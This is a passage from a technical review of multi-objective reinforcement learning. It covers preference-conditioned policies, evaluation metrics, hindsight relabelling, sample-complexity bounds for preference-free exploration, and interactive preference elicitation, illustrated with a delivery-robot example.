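and then takes the action with the highest F(s, a, z)·z in each state. The vector z does the job of the weight vector, except that training has produced the features it refers to. Researchers call this zero-shot reinforcement learning, because the system needs no further training after it receives the reward function.

Behavioural foundation models apply the idea on a larger scale. In 2025, Tirinzoni and colleagues described one for a simulated humanoid, which they trained using unlabelled recordings of human movement. A user can give it a reward function, a pose to reach or a movement to imitate.

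Compression limits which preferences such a system can serve, because two reward functions with the same z produce the same behaviour, even if their users want different things. The system also doesn't help elicit those preferences. A robot owner who can't put a number on how much speed matters will probably find it no easier to write a reward function.

### What the usual measures miss

A network may take weights as an input without its behavior changing with them. The two most common measures of success can miss this, as the delivery robot example shows.

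Hypervolume is the size of the region that a set of results dominates, measured from a reference point. With (0, 0) as the reference point, the robot's A, B and D have a hypervolume of 61. A network that always produced B, whatever the weights, would score 56, or 92% of that. If better training raised its fixed result from (8, 7) to (9, 8), it would score 72, more than the network that responds to the weights.

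Expected utility is the average utility over many weight vectors. In the definition that de las Heras Molins and colleagues examine, the utility for each weight vector is that of the best result anywhere in the set. For the robot's three owners, a perfect network scores (9.1 + 7.5 + 9.1)/3 = 8.57. Suppose the network has the weights backwards and produces D for the owner who wants speed and A for the one who wants to save energy. The set of results is the same, so expected utility is still 8.57 and hypervolume still 61.

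Bonin, Strickland and Durand (2026), in *On Preference Coverage Collapse from Hindsight Relabeling in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, use a stricter definition that counts only the result the policy achieves when it receives those weights. The backwards network would then score 3.77, but the network that always produces B would still score 7.5, more than a responsive network that drives badly might achieve.

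In May 2026, de las Heras Molins and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice. They trained a preference-conditioned policy and two policies that don't take weights as input, one of them an ordinary policy with a single reward. The tasks were Tetris, Snake and a multiplayer battle arena game, each with three objectives. The researchers trained 30 agents per method and game and tested the best one with 30 evenly spaced weight vectors. They then calculated the rank correlation between each objective's weight and its return, which is 1 if a higher weight always brings a higher return and 0 if the return tends neither to rise nor to fall as the weight increases.

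| Game | Hypervolume, ordinary policy | Hypervolume, conditioned policy | Rank correlations, conditioned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battle arena | 1.33 | 0.37 | experience 0.74, deaths 0.52, towers 0.06 |
| Snake | 1.17 | 1.02 | deaths 0.96, food −0.16, corpses −0.66 |
| Tetris | 0.13 | 0.43 | combos 0.87, dropping 0.73, rotation 0.70 |

In two of the three games, the ordinary policy had higher hypervolume and expected utility than the conditioned policy, although nobody could steer it. The conditioned policy responded very unevenly to its weights. In Tetris, all three weights had clear effects, but in the battle arena the weight on towers had almost none, and in Snake a higher weight on corpses tended to bring a lower return for them. The researchers suggest flaws in the reward design, the training or the structure of the game as possible causes.

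But a low rank correlation doesn't prove that a policy is bad. With three objectives, even a perfect policy may deliver less of an objective when its weight rises, because the other weights change as well. Suppose the policy can choose between returns of (3, 3, 0) and (2, 0, 5). The first option is better at weights of (0.4, 0.6, 0), and the second is better at (0.5, 0, 0.5). Both choices are right, yet the return on the first objective falls from 3 to 2 as its weight rises from 0.4 to 0.5. Rank correlation is therefore most useful alongside measures of utility.

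### Relabelling that narrows the range

In September 2026, Bonin and colleagues reported a failure caused by how some methods reuse experience. Hindsight relabelling was first used for tasks with a goal. If a robot sets out for shelf 4 but ends up at shelf 6, the system can store the run as a successful trip to shelf 6. Some researchers applied this to preferences by replacing the requested weights with the trade-off the robot achieved. If the robot was given weights of (0.5, 0.5) but collected nine times as much reward for speed as for energy saving, its run is labelled (0.9, 0.1).

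The analogy is weak because a robot that has reached shelf 6 has shown one way to get there, while a clumsy run that happened to favour speed doesn't show what an owner who values speed would want. Envelope Q-learning avoids this problem by drawing the new weights at random, regardless of what happened in the run.

Bonin and colleagues tested relabelling with four algorithms on nine simulated control tasks, 36 settings in all, and used at least 16 random seeds wherever a claim depended on the comparison. They first had to fix the usual relabelling formula, which sets negative totals to zero and so could never give any weight to an objective that is always a penalty, such as energy use. Even with this fix, relabelling hurt in 19 settings, made no clear difference in 16 and helped in one. In the worst case, expected utility fell by four standard deviations.

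The proposed explanation is that relabelling concentrates training on the few trade-offs that the robot happens to achieve. For example, a simulated one-legged hopper that falls after a few dozen steps always ends up with similar labels. In the settings that relabelling harmed, utility fell below 90% of its normal level for an average of 69% of the possible weights. This figure doesn't establish the cause of the damage, because it comes from the same results as expected utility.

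Two further experiments provide better evidence. In one, the researchers varied the share of steps they relabelled for the hopper. Relabelling half the steps did no harm, relabelling three quarters did some, and relabelling all of them reduced utility by about 3.5 standard deviations. Apparently a minority of steps with the original weights was enough to keep the range of training weights wide. In the other, they combined 75% of the requested weights with 25% of the achieved ones, so a request for (0.5, 0.5) that achieved (0.9, 0.1) was relabelled as (0.6, 0.4).

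With this mixture, 16 of the 19 harmed settings recovered, and the share of badly served weights across the 19 fell from 69% to 6%. One previously unaffected setting got worse. The tasks had only two or three objectives, so it is unclear how the mixture would perform with more. Rejecting the relabelled steps that fitted the network's predictions worst worked less well, as one would expect if the problem is the range of weights and not noise in the labels.

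### Humanoid robots

The best evidence that one policy can follow its weights outside a benchmark comes from Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), whose *PCHC* describes preference-conditioned control of a Unitree G1, a commercial humanoid robot. One task is to get up after a fall, with a trade-off between saving energy and withstanding pushes. In simulation, the researchers tested five weight vectors in 1,000 parallel trials each:

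| Weights (energy, robustness) | Average energy (joules) | Still standing after strong pushes |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 463 | 62% |
| (0.75, 0.25) | 481 | 68% |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 518 | 76% |
| (0.25, 0.75) | 583 | 92% |
| (0, 1) | 666 | 97% |
| Baseline with a fixed trade-off | 550 | 69% |

Both columns rise steadily with the weight on robustness, and at equal weights the policy does better than the baseline on both objectives. In a walking task, changing the weights lengthened the average stride from 0.42 to 0.79 metres, but the robot's deviation from its path also grew, from 0.23 to 0.85 metres. Li and colleagues trained separate policies for particular weights and found that the single policy performed about as well. They demonstrated the two extreme settings on the real robot, and the results differed in the expected direction.

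The policy may succeed partly because the user's weights apply only to the two competing objectives, while the rewards for standing up or walking keep a fixed importance. Otherwise, too much emphasis on saving energy could teach the robot to stay on the floor. The policy also combines five small expert networks, using a formula based on the weights to determine how much each contributes. The design is mainly suitable for two objectives.

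In *One Policy, Many Styles* (October 2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues increased the number of objectives to five: energy, arm swing, foot clearance, step width and smoothness. They worked only in simulation, using two separate software systems, and asked when training should combine the objectives. Training can combine them at the start by weighting the rewards, or keep them separate and combine the advantages later, as Li and colleagues do. The researchers raised each style's weight from 0.05 to 0.95 and measured how steeply that style's reward changed (response) and how steeply the other four rewards changed on average (leakage).

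| System | Combined at | Response | Leakage | Hypervolume | Falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoMotions | rewards | 0.454 | 0.285 | 0.316 | 7.4% |
| ProtoMotions | advantages | 0.232 | 0.108 | 0.109 | 8.0% |
| MimicKit | rewards | 0.510 | 0.402 | 0.238 | 0.34% |
| MimicKit | advantages | 0.485 | 0.350 | 0.298 | 0.25% |

In both systems, combining the rewards early gave the stronger response, and combining the advantages later gave less leakage. In MimicKit, though, the difference in response was small compared with the variation between training runs. A different method scored higher on hypervolume in each system, so hypervolume would have been a poor guide to either response strength or leakage.

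Some leakage is also what the user asked for. The weights sum to one, so giving arm swing more weight gives the other styles less, and a policy that follows its weights should do worse on those styles. In ProtoMotions, late combination separated the styles more cleanly, but it also made the policy much worse at walking in the right direction at the right speed. The score for this, which the style weights don't affect, was 0.41 with late combination and 0.76 with early combination.

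## How much more experience does readiness for any preference take?

A simulated humanoid can fall over thousands of times using few resources, but a delivery robot that learns in a real building uses time, electricity and spare parts on every run. It therefore matters how many extra runs the robot needs if the user doesn't specify preference weights until after training.

Wu, Braverman and Yang (2020), in *Accommodating Picky Customers*, studied this question for environments small enough to describe in a table. Their example is a self-driving car, whose developers can't know whether the next passenger will want a steady ride or fast acceleration. In what they call preference-free exploration, the system gathers experience without knowing the weights, so that it can compute a good policy for any weights it receives later.

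### One set of data for every owner

The task has two phases. In the exploration phase, the system completes K episodes of H steps each and records where its actions lead. In the planning phase, it receives a weight vector w and must compute a policy π_w from its records, without taking any more actions. It can then do the same for other weight vectors.

Wu and colleagues assume that the system already knows the reward vector for every state and action, and has to learn only the transition probabilities. The robot would know how each action scores on speed and energy in each state, but not how often a fast corner ends in a skid. The exploration succeeds if

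P(V\*(w) − V(π_w, w) ≤ ε for every w) ≥ 1 − δ

Here V\*(w) is the best achievable utility for weights w, and V(π_w, w) is the utility of the computed policy. The owner tolerates a loss of up to ε and a probability of up to δ that the exploration fails.

Because the words "for every w" are inside the brackets, a single successful exploration phase works for all owners. A weaker guarantee would apply to each weight vector separately. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 owners, it would allow an average of 50 owners to lose more than ε. The stronger guarantee gives at least a 95% chance that no owner loses more than ε.

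Wu and colleagues proved that the number of episodes their algorithm needs is of the order

min(d, S) × H³SA/ε²

where d is the number of objectives, S the number of states and A the number of actions. They also gave a lower bound for any algorithm, of the order

min(d, S) × H²SA/ε²

Both formulas leave out constants and logarithms and assume that ε is small. Rewards are between 0 and 1 at each step, so the utility of an episode is between 0 and H. Halving the tolerated loss quadruples the number of episodes. The two bounds differ by a factor of H. Wu and colleagues attribute this difference to their algorithm having to explore in the same way for all preferences.

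### Exploring with the weights set to zero

The algorithm seeks out whatever it has rarely tried. In each episode, it goes through these steps:

1. Estimate the transition probabilities from the records so far.
2. Give each combination of state and action a bonus that shrinks as the number of visits, N, grows. The main part of the bonus is proportional to √(min(d, S)H²/N).
3. Set the weights to zero, so that the real rewards vanish, and find the policy that would collect the largest total bonus.
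4. Follow that policy for one episode and record what happens.

If the robot has driven up a ramp 4 times and along a corridor 400 times, the main part of the bonus is ten times as large for the ramp. The third step plans the whole episode, so the robot will cross the familiar corridor to reach an unfamiliar ramp at the end.

Once an owner supplies weights, the algorithm picks an episode at random and uses only the records from before it, because the proof bounds the average loss over all episodes. It then restores the real rewards and computes the best policy under the transition probabilities estimated from those records, with a smaller bonus.

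A bound on the loss links the phases. With high probability, the loss for any weights is at most e (about 2.7) times the largest total bonus still available to an explorer. Once no route offers much bonus, the loss is therefore probably small for every owner.

The exploration phase uses the number of objectives but not the rewards themselves. If the operators later decide to score noise near bedrooms as a fourth objective, they can score the old records on it if the recorded states show where the bedrooms are. The guarantee still holds only if they originally collected enough data for four objectives instead of three.

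### Where the factor min(d, S) comes from

For a single weight vector, the system has to estimate the average value of the states that an action leads to. After N visits, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error is at most

H√(log(2/δ)/(2N))

To be right about M weight vectors at once, the system can allow each a failure probability of δ/M. This replaces log(2/δ) with log(2M/δ), so the number of visits grows only with the logarithm of M.

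There are infinitely many weight vectors, but changing the weights by x in total changes the best achievable utility by at most Hx. So it is enough to check a grid of weight vectors about ε/H apart, which needs at most (3H/ε)ᵈ points. The logarithm of this number is d × log(3H/ε), which is why d appears in the bound.

For example, with three objectives, ten steps and ε = 0.1, the grid has up to 27 million points. If δ = 0.05, log(2/δ) is 3.7 and log(2M/δ) is 20.8, so covering all 27 million points takes less than six times as many visits as covering one. The exact multiple depends on the logarithms that the bounds omit.

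The proof can put the grid over the possible values instead of the weights. A value function is a list of S numbers, one for each state, so this grid has at most (3H/ε)ˢ points, however many objectives there are. Using the smaller of the two grids gives the factor of min(d, S) in the bound.

### A building with 1,000 states

Suppose the robot's building has 1,000 states and its owners care about three objectives. Preparing the robot for any weighting of those objectives then multiplies the main term of the bound by min(3, 1,000) = 3. If an owner may demand any reward function, the factor is 1,000.

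The full bound also has a second term, H²S²A/ε, which matters less as ε shrinks. With four actions, ten steps and a tolerated loss of 0.1, the numbers of episodes are:

| The robot must be ready for | Factor | Main term | Second term |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known weight vector | 1 | 0.4 billion | 4 billion |
| Any weights on three objectives | 3 | 1.2 billion | 4 billion |
| Any reward function | 1,000 | 400 billion | 4 billion |

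These figures are useful only for comparing the rows, since they ignore constants and logarithms and describe the worst possible environment. For three objectives, the main term is the larger one only when ε is below 0.03. At ε = 0.1, the total rises from 4.4 billion to 5.2 billion for three objectives and to 404 billion for arbitrary rewards.

In this setting, preparing for a few named objectives takes much less experience than preparing for every possible reward. If rewards are arbitrary, any group of states could be the valuable one, so the robot has to accurately estimate the probability of reaching each of them. It only needs accurate estimates of certain averages when there are three objectives.

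Jin and colleagues introduced the harder task, reward-free exploration, in 2020. They proved that it requires at least on the order of H²S²A/ε² episodes, and asked whether it becomes easier when the rewards have a simpler structure. Wu and colleagues' upper bound partly answers that question, since having few objectives is one such structure.

Later work has confirmed that preparing for arbitrary rewards takes a lot of experience. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) raised the lower bound to H³S²A/ε² for environments whose transition probabilities may differ from step to step. This matches the best existing algorithms up to logarithmic factors. If the reward function comes from a fairly small class fixed in advance, the paper's own algorithm has a main term of H³SA/ε², which is smaller by a factor of S.

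The second term isn't always necessary either. *Optimal Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) removes it for a system that knows a list of M reward functions from the start and needs a good policy for each. About H³SA log M/ε² episodes are then enough. The algorithm keeps an optimistic and a cautious estimate for each reward function, and practises more on those where the two are far apart. But the guarantee doesn't extend to mixtures of the listed reward functions. In the earlier example, a robot that is ready for owners who care only about speed or only about energy has A and D, but an owner who weights the two equally needs B.

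### Does each new objective really add to the cost?

A hundred objectives may not take about 100 times as much experience as one, although the factor min(d, S) suggests they do. Wang (2026) gives two reasons to doubt that figure in *Near-Minimax Sample Complexity for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning under Generative Models*.

The proof of the lower bound by Wu and colleagues has a flaw. It uses a small environment in which each action leads to one of d end states, each with a probability between (1 − ε)/d and (1 + ε)/d. Each objective gives a reward of 1 in its own end state and 0 elsewhere. Since the weights sum to one, every action has a utility between (1 − ε)/d and (1 + ε)/d. With 100 objectives, the best and worst actions therefore differ by at most 0.02ε, so a system could choose at random without exploring and still be accurate enough. In the version by Jin and colleagues, a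 reward function could give a reward of 1 in half of the end states at once, so the choice of action mattered far more.

The other reason is a better upper bound, although for a different kind of access. Wang assumes a simulator that can start from any state and action on request. The rewards are discounted, and H stands for 1/(1 − γ), roughly the number of steps that matter. The number of simulator queries needed for all weights is then of the order

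min(S, 1 + ln d) × H³SA/ε²

Wang also proved a matching lower bound, up to logarithms of the other quantities. For a single known reward, the cost in this setting is of the order H³SA/ε², so the factor in front really is the price of being ready for any weights. With 1,000 states, the two results give these factors:

| Objectives | Factor in Wu and colleagues' upper bound | Factor in Wang's bound |
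|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 2.1 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.6 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 7.9 |
| Any reward function | 1,000 | 1,000 |

The columns count different things, episodes and single queries, so only their growth is comparable. For three objectives there is no real disagreement.

Wang's improvement comes from using a grid with fewer points. A weighted mixture of many objectives is close to a plain average of a short list of them, with repeats allowed. For example, weights of (0.62, 0.38) are close to an average of six copies of the first objective and four of the second. The required list length k depends on the accuracy needed and, weakly, on the numbers of states and actions, but not on the number of objectives d. There are at most dᵏ such lists, and the logarithm of that number is k × ln d.

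High accuracy requires long lists, which on their own would cancel the gain. Wang therefore starts with a rough approximation and adds smaller and smaller corrections. Each finer level has more possible corrections, but each correction varies less, and the two effects balance.

The lower bound shows how many objectives it would take for readiness to require much more experience. It uses a separate objective for every possible group of end states, or 2ⁿ objectives for n end states. For the factor in Wang's formula to reach 1,000, the robot's number of objectives would need to be 434 digits long.

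However, a real robot can't start from any state on request. For ordinary episodes, Chen and Zhang get a logarithmic factor for a list of rewards, and Wu and colleagues get a factor of min(d, S) for every mixture. Neither shows that a logarithmic factor is enough for every mixture in ordinary episodes.

### When each episode brings new weights

Wu and colleagues also considered a system that is already in service. A new passenger announces a weight vector before each episode, and the system has to serve this passenger while it is still learning. An adversary may choose the weights to make things as hard as possible. Regret is the total utility lost over K episodes, compared with the best policy for each passenger:

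regret = Σ (V\*(wₖ) − V(πₖ, wₖ))

Here wₖ is the weight vector for episode k and πₖ is the policy the system uses. This comparison is stricter than the one in most research on changing rewards, which compares the learner with the best single policy for the whole period.

Their algorithm explores much as before, but plans with the current passenger's weights instead of zeros. Its regret is at most of the order

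√(min(d, S) × H²SAK)

The average loss per passenger therefore halves each time the number of passengers quadruples. Wu and colleagues also derived a matching lower bound, but they relied on the lower bound for preference-free exploration, so Wang's objection applies to theirs too.

They tested this version in a random environment with 20 states, five actions, ten steps and 15 objectives. They used random sequences of weights because computing the hardest possible sequence was infeasible. Over 5,000 episodes, the algorithm's regret grew more and more slowly, while the best fixed policy lost utility at a steady rate. In runs with between 1 and 30 objectives, regret rose with the number of objectives but always levelled off in the same way.

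### Each request still needs a policy

Exploration gives the system data from which it can compute the policy that the owner wants when a request arrives, so it doesn't have to compute a whole convex coverage set. In the earlier example with ten stages and 20 objectives, a complete set needed 1,024 policies, but readiness for any preference multiplies the experience needed by at most 20.

With a table, planning for the building with 1,000 states takes about H × S × A × S = 40 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in a fraction of a second. With a large neural network, the same step could require a training run on stored data for every new weight vector, unless the designers use the data to train a preference-conditioned policy in advance. Wang's bound covers only simulator queries, not computation.

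The planning phase can also use utility functions other than weighted sums. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) separates exploration from planning in the same way for Tchebycheff utility, which is based on a policy's largest weighted shortfall from an ideal point. Suppose the ideal point for the delivery robot is (10, 10). C is worth (5, 8), so its shortfalls are 5 and 2. With weights of (0.3, 0.7), its largest weighted shortfall is 1.5, compared with 2.1 for B, 2.7 for D and 6.3 for A. C is therefore the best of the four, though it would not be the best under any weighted sum.

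### Large neural networks

These bounds are too large to be useful for a robot that sees through a camera. They increase with the number of states, and even a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels has 2¹⁰⁰ possible versions, about 10³⁰. Visit counts also stop working, because nearly every image is new and its bonus never shrinks.

*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity in Reward-Free Kernel-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes beyond tables by analysing the same two phases for kernel methods, which make predictions about a new state from its similarity to states already visited. This is a step towards neural networks, but the analysis requires the environment to be smooth in a particular mathematical sense. Ridel and Cohen leave larger environments and experiments to future work.

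The comparison between the rows of the table may carry over to neural systems better than the totals, since these systems can also reuse each recorded step for many weight vectors. But the bounds assume the system explores systematically, and many neural systems don't. A common method, ε-greedy exploration, usually takes the action that currently looks best and occasionally a random one. *Demonstration Guided Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a task like a combination lock, in which only the right sequence of actions earns any reward. With two actions and 20 steps, a robot acting at random would need about a million attempts to find one particular sequence. Each extra step doubles that number, whereas the bounds above grow only with H² or H³. Having several preferences makes the search harder still, because different weights can require different sequences.

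Neural training also tends to aim for a weaker guarantee, because it usually maximises average utility over randomly drawn weights. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) proves that this can favour a policy that performs poorly on a difficult region of preferences. Suppose one policy loses no utility on 90% of weight vectors and 1 unit on the rest, while another loses 0.2 on all of them. The average losses are 0.1 and 0.2, so training favours the first policy, even though one user in ten would lose five times as much utility with it as with the second.

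## How does each answer from the user narrow the search?

A system that asks the user questions can rule out some weight vectors after each answer and then search only for solutions that suit the rest. Researchers have developed this approach most fully for problems such as designing networks or planning routes, where a computer can find the exact best solution once it is given the weights.

### Cutting the weight space

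As in the method of Zionts and Wallenius, every answer becomes an inequality. If the user prefers solution x to solution y and utility is a weighted sum, the weights must satisfy

w·(V(x) − V(y)) ≥ 0

If the delivery robot's owner prefers B, worth (8, 7), to D, worth (1, 10), then 7w − 3(1 − w) ≥ 0, where w is the weight on speed. So w is at least 0.3.

With two objectives, the possible weights form a line, and each answer cuts it at a point. With three, they form a triangle with all the weight on one objective at each corner, and each answer cuts it along a straight line. With more objectives, the cut is a plane or its higher-dimensional equivalent. The cut always runs through the weights at which x and y are equally good, so the choice of question determines where it falls, and the answer determines which side to keep.

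The system also needs a rule for when to stop asking questions. Benabbou and Lust use three measures of how much the user could still lose. Let W be the set of weight vectors that fit all the answers so far.

- Pairwise max regret is the most the user could lose by accepting x instead of y: PMR(x, y) = max over w in W of w·(V(y) − V(x)).
- Max regret is the most the user could lose by accepting x instead of any other solution: MR(x) = max over y of PMR(x, y).
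- Minimax regret is the lowest max regret that any solution achieves: MMR = min over x of MR(x).

For example, suppose the answers so far show that the weight on speed is between 0.6 and 0.9. An owner who accepts B loses most if the weight is 0.9, where A is worth 9.1 and B is worth 7.9. An owner who accepts A loses most if the weight is 0.6, where B is worth 7.6 and A is worth 6.4. Both policies have a max regret of 1.2. The max regret is 3.8 for C and 7.2 for D, so the minimax regret is 1.2.

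If the minimax regret is zero, some solution is at least as good as every alternative for all the remaining weights. The user's true weights are among them if the answers were correct, so further questions can't lead to a better solution. A designer can also stop earlier, once the minimax regret falls below a tolerance δ. The regret never rises, because each answer only removes possible weights.

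Calculating these regrets for every pair of solutions would take far too long on a large problem, and for policies in a Markov decision process even finding the one with minimax regret can be computationally hard. Benabbou and Lust avoid most of the work by looking only at the corners of W:

1. Find the corners of the remaining set of weights.
2. Solve the problem at each corner with an ordinary single-objective solver.
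3. Calculate the minimax regret among the solutions found, and stop if it is at most δ.
4. Otherwise, ask the user to compare two of these solutions, cut the set of weights and start again.

As in optimistic linear support, the corners are enough because utility is linear in the weights. A solution that loses at most δ at each corner therefore loses at most δ everywhere in between. The guarantee again depends on an exact solver.

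### Choosing a network in three questions

Benabbou and Lust illustrate the method with a network of five points and seven possible links, each with three costs. The user wants to connect the points with the spanning tree with the lowest weighted cost. The method starts with the whole triangle of weights and δ = 0.

| Question | Costs of the trees found at the corners | Minimax regret | User's answer | Share of the triangle left |
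|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (15, 17, 14), (23, 8, 16), (17, 16, 11) | 8 | (23, 8, 16) is better than (15, 17, 14) | 43% |
| 2 | (23, 8, 16), (17, 16, 11), (19, 9, 14) | 1.18 | (17, 16, 11) is better than (23, 8, 16) | 9% |
| 3 | (17, 16, 11), (19, 9, 14) | 1.18 | (19, 9, 14) is better than (17, 16, 11) | 7% |

The first answer means that a saving of 9 on the second cost matters more to this user than paying 8 more on the first and 2 more on the third:

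8w₁ + 2w₃ ≤ 9w₂

Since the weights sum to one, this is the same as w₂ ≥ (2 + 6w₁)/11. In a plot of w₂ against w₁, the original triangle has an area of 0.5. The remaining triangle has a side of length 0.82 along the vertical axis and extends 0.53 to the right, so its area is about 0.217, or 43% of the original. The other shares in the table follow from the later cuts in the same way.

The tree the user ends up with, (19, 9, 14), isn't the best at any of the original corners, so the method finds it only because the first answer creates new corners.

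The remaining area is a poor measure of progress. The second answer removes about four fifths of it but leaves the minimax regret at 1.18, because it does not remove the corner where the regret is largest. The third answer removes only a quarter of what is left but reduces the minimax regret to zero. The tree (19, 9, 14) is then the best at all four corners, so the method stops.

The system has learned fairly little about the weights. The weight on the first cost could be anything from 0 to 0.43, and the weight on the third anything from 0.15 to 0.70. The user might not care about the first cost at all, and the choice of tree would still be the same. The system needed nine solves to get this far, if it doesn't solve again at corners it has already tried.

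### How many questions larger problems take

Benabbou and Lust also tested the method on randomly generated networks with 50 or 100 points. Their simulated users had random weights and never made a mistake. The system chose which trees to compare in one of three ways: at random, by taking the two trees with the most different costs, or by pairing the tree with the lowest max regret with its strongest rival. Picking the most different trees generally required the fewest questions. These are its averages over 30 runs with 100 points and δ = 0, alongside an older method that asks questions while it is still building a tree:

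| Objectives | Questions | Solves | Time (seconds) | Questions, asking while building | Time (seconds), asking while building |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.6 | 10.6 | 8.9 | 13.6 | 14.6 |
| 3 | 17.4 | 37.2 | 19.0 | 31.1 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 28.4 | 129.9 | 30.1 | 51.2 | 54.7 |
| 5 | 39.2 | 411.5 | 42.1 | 71.7 | 76.4 |
| 6 | 49.1 | 1,259.3 | 52.3 | 93.5 | 100.3 |

Each extra objective added about ten questions but roughly tripled the number of solves, because regions with more dimensions have more corners. Benabbou and Lust warn that the number of corners can grow exponentially with the number of objectives. This growth hardly matters for spanning trees, because each solve is very fast. They also tested the method on the much harder travelling salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip through a set of cities. With six objectives and 100 cities, the method needed about 42 questions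 and 1,015 solves, which took almost ten minutes.

Nearly 50 questions would still be a lot for a real person. On average, the method had found the best tree after 38.7 questions, and the last ten or so only proved that it was the best. With a tolerance of 10% of the largest possible error, 20 questions were enough in every case. Pairing the current favourite with its strongest rival, a common strategy, took 75.7 questions with six objectives. The favourite often stays the same after an answer, so the user has to keep comparing it with new rivals.

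Benabbou and Perny's older method, published in 2015, builds a tree one link at a time and asks the user to compare individual links. It took longer and needed almost twice as many questions for most numbers of objectives, even when it also picked the most different options. In its original form, with favourites and rivals, it needed 146 questions for six objectives. Benabbou and Lust conclude that questions about parts of a solution are less informative than questions about complete solutions from the corners.

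This is evidence against asking as early as possible, at least when computing a complete solution takes little compute. However, the older method had smaller errors when the user answered only a few questions. It also guarantees that the number of questions grows at most polynomially with the size of the problem, while the newer method has no such guarantee.

### Two questions for the robot's owner

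Suppose the robot's owner puts a weight of 0.6 on speed, but the system doesn't know this. The corner method begins by solving at weights of 0 and 1, and finds D and A. The minimax regret is 9. The owner prefers A, so the weight is at least 0.5. Solving at the new corner, 0.5, produces B, and the minimax regret falls to 2. The owner then prefers B to A, so the weight is at most 0.75. Solving at 0.75 finds nothing better than B, so the minimax regret is zero and the system delivers B.

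This takes four solves and two questions, whereas optimistic linear support took five solves and no questions to find the full set of A, B and D. With two objectives and so few policies, asking the user saves only one solve.

The corner method can avoid more solves when the full set is large. With two objectives, each question creates one new corner, so the number of solves is two more than the number of questions. Finding a full set of 50 policies would normally take 99 solves. If nine questions were enough to choose from them, the corner method would need 11.

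### Recovering the weights themselves

*Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback* (Shao, Cohen and colleagues, 2023) describes how a system can also find the weights directly in a Markov decision process. The method first uses the user's comparisons to choose a benchmark from the policies that are best for a single objective. It then works out how much other policies are worth to the user relative to the benchmark, by having the user compare them with mixtures of the benchmark and a policy that does nothing.

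The robot's owner would start by preferring A to D. The next question might be whether D is better than a robot that runs A half the time and otherwise stays put. At the owner's true weights, D is worth 4.6 and this mixture 3.2, so the owner prefers D. If A runs 75% of the time, the mixture is worth 4.8 and the owner prefers the mixture. Further questions with 62.5%, 68.75% and 71.875% lead to a tie, which means that D is worth 0.71875 times as much as A:

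0.71875 × (9w + 1) = 10 − 9w

The solution is w = 0.6. Finding it took six questions instead of two, but the answers would remain useful if the robot later acquired new policies.

Shao and colleagues proved that the number of questions is at most on the order of k log(k/ε), where k is the number of objectives and ε is the smallest difference in utility that the user notices. Doubling the number of objectives therefore slightly more than doubles the bound. The loss grows with the cube root of ε, so cutting the guaranteed loss to a tenth requires a user who can notice differences one-thousandth the size.

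The theorem depends on strong assumptions. The system must know exactly how the environment works, the utility must be a weighted sum, and doing nothing must be possible and worth zero on every objective. The user may call two policies indistinguishable when they differ by ε or less, but must answer correctly whenever the difference is larger.

### When an answer is wrong

Users sometimes misread a question or press the wrong button, and a single mistake can permanently rule out the true weights. Suppose the owner's weight on speed is 0.9, but they accidentally choose D over A. The corner method then limits the weight to at most 0.5. It next finds B, and the owner correctly chooses B over D. The method now calculates a minimax regret of zero, so it delivers B and never shows A again, even though the owner's actual regret is 1.2.

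The method cannot detect a wrong answer, because the user's answers never contradict each other. Each of the two solutions it shows is the best at some corner of the remaining region, so part of the region is left whichever one the user picks.

A common remedy is to give each weight vector a probability, which an answer can lower without reducing it to zero. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, assume that the user compares the two utilities correctly except for a random error with standard deviation σ. The probability of preferring x is then

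P(x preferred | w) = Φ(w·(V(x) − V(y))/σ)

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. By Bayes' rule, the system multiplies the old probability of each weight vector by the probability of the answer under that vector, and rescales the results so that they sum to one.

Suppose the owner's weight on speed is equally likely to be 0.6 or 0.9, and σ = 1. A is better by 1.2 if the weight is 0.9, and B is better by 1.2 if it is 0.6, so the owner chooses the better option 88% of the time in either case. If the true weight is 0.9 and the owner mistakenly chooses B, the probability that the weight is 0.9 drops from 50% to 12%. A correct answer to the same question brings it back to 50%, and another raises it to 88%.

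Bourdache and colleagues also use the expected loss instead of the worst possible loss. After the mistaken answer, the expected regret would be 0.14 for B (12% of 1.2) and 1.06 for A. The system recommends the solution with the lowest maximum expected regret, or asks the user to compare it with the strongest alternative.

They tested this on choosing from 100 items within a budget, with five objectives and several million Pareto-optimal selections. They compared the Bayesian method with one that cuts away weights permanently, setting σ so that simulated users answered 24% of the questions wrongly. The cutting method needed fewer questions, but in three quarters of the 50 test problems it never achieved more than 90% of the best possible utility. The Bayesian method achieved at least 95% in three quarters of the problems from the sixth question onwards.

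The test favoured the Bayesian method, though, because the simulated users' errors followed the formula that the method assumes. Each user also cared about only one of the five objectives. Repeating questions corrects random slips, but it wouldn't correct a misunderstanding that causes the same wrong answer each time. For example, an owner might think that a high energy score means high consumption.

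Correct answers can also look like mistakes if the utility isn't a weighted sum. The owner who insists on an energy score of at least 8 prefers C to B, which implies a weight on speed below 0.25. The same owner prefers C to D because C is faster, which implies a weight above a third. No weight satisfies both conditions, even though the owner's answers are consistent.

*An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (Quadt, Čule and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by learning a decision tree instead of weights. The tree splits the possible outcomes at thresholds, such as an energy score of 8, and estimates how much the user likes each group. The user can read the tree to see what the system has learned. In tests with simulated users who answered four rounds of questions, the method was better than two alternatives at finding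 the most preferred solution, but the rest of its final solutions were slightly worse on average.

### Questions that people can answer

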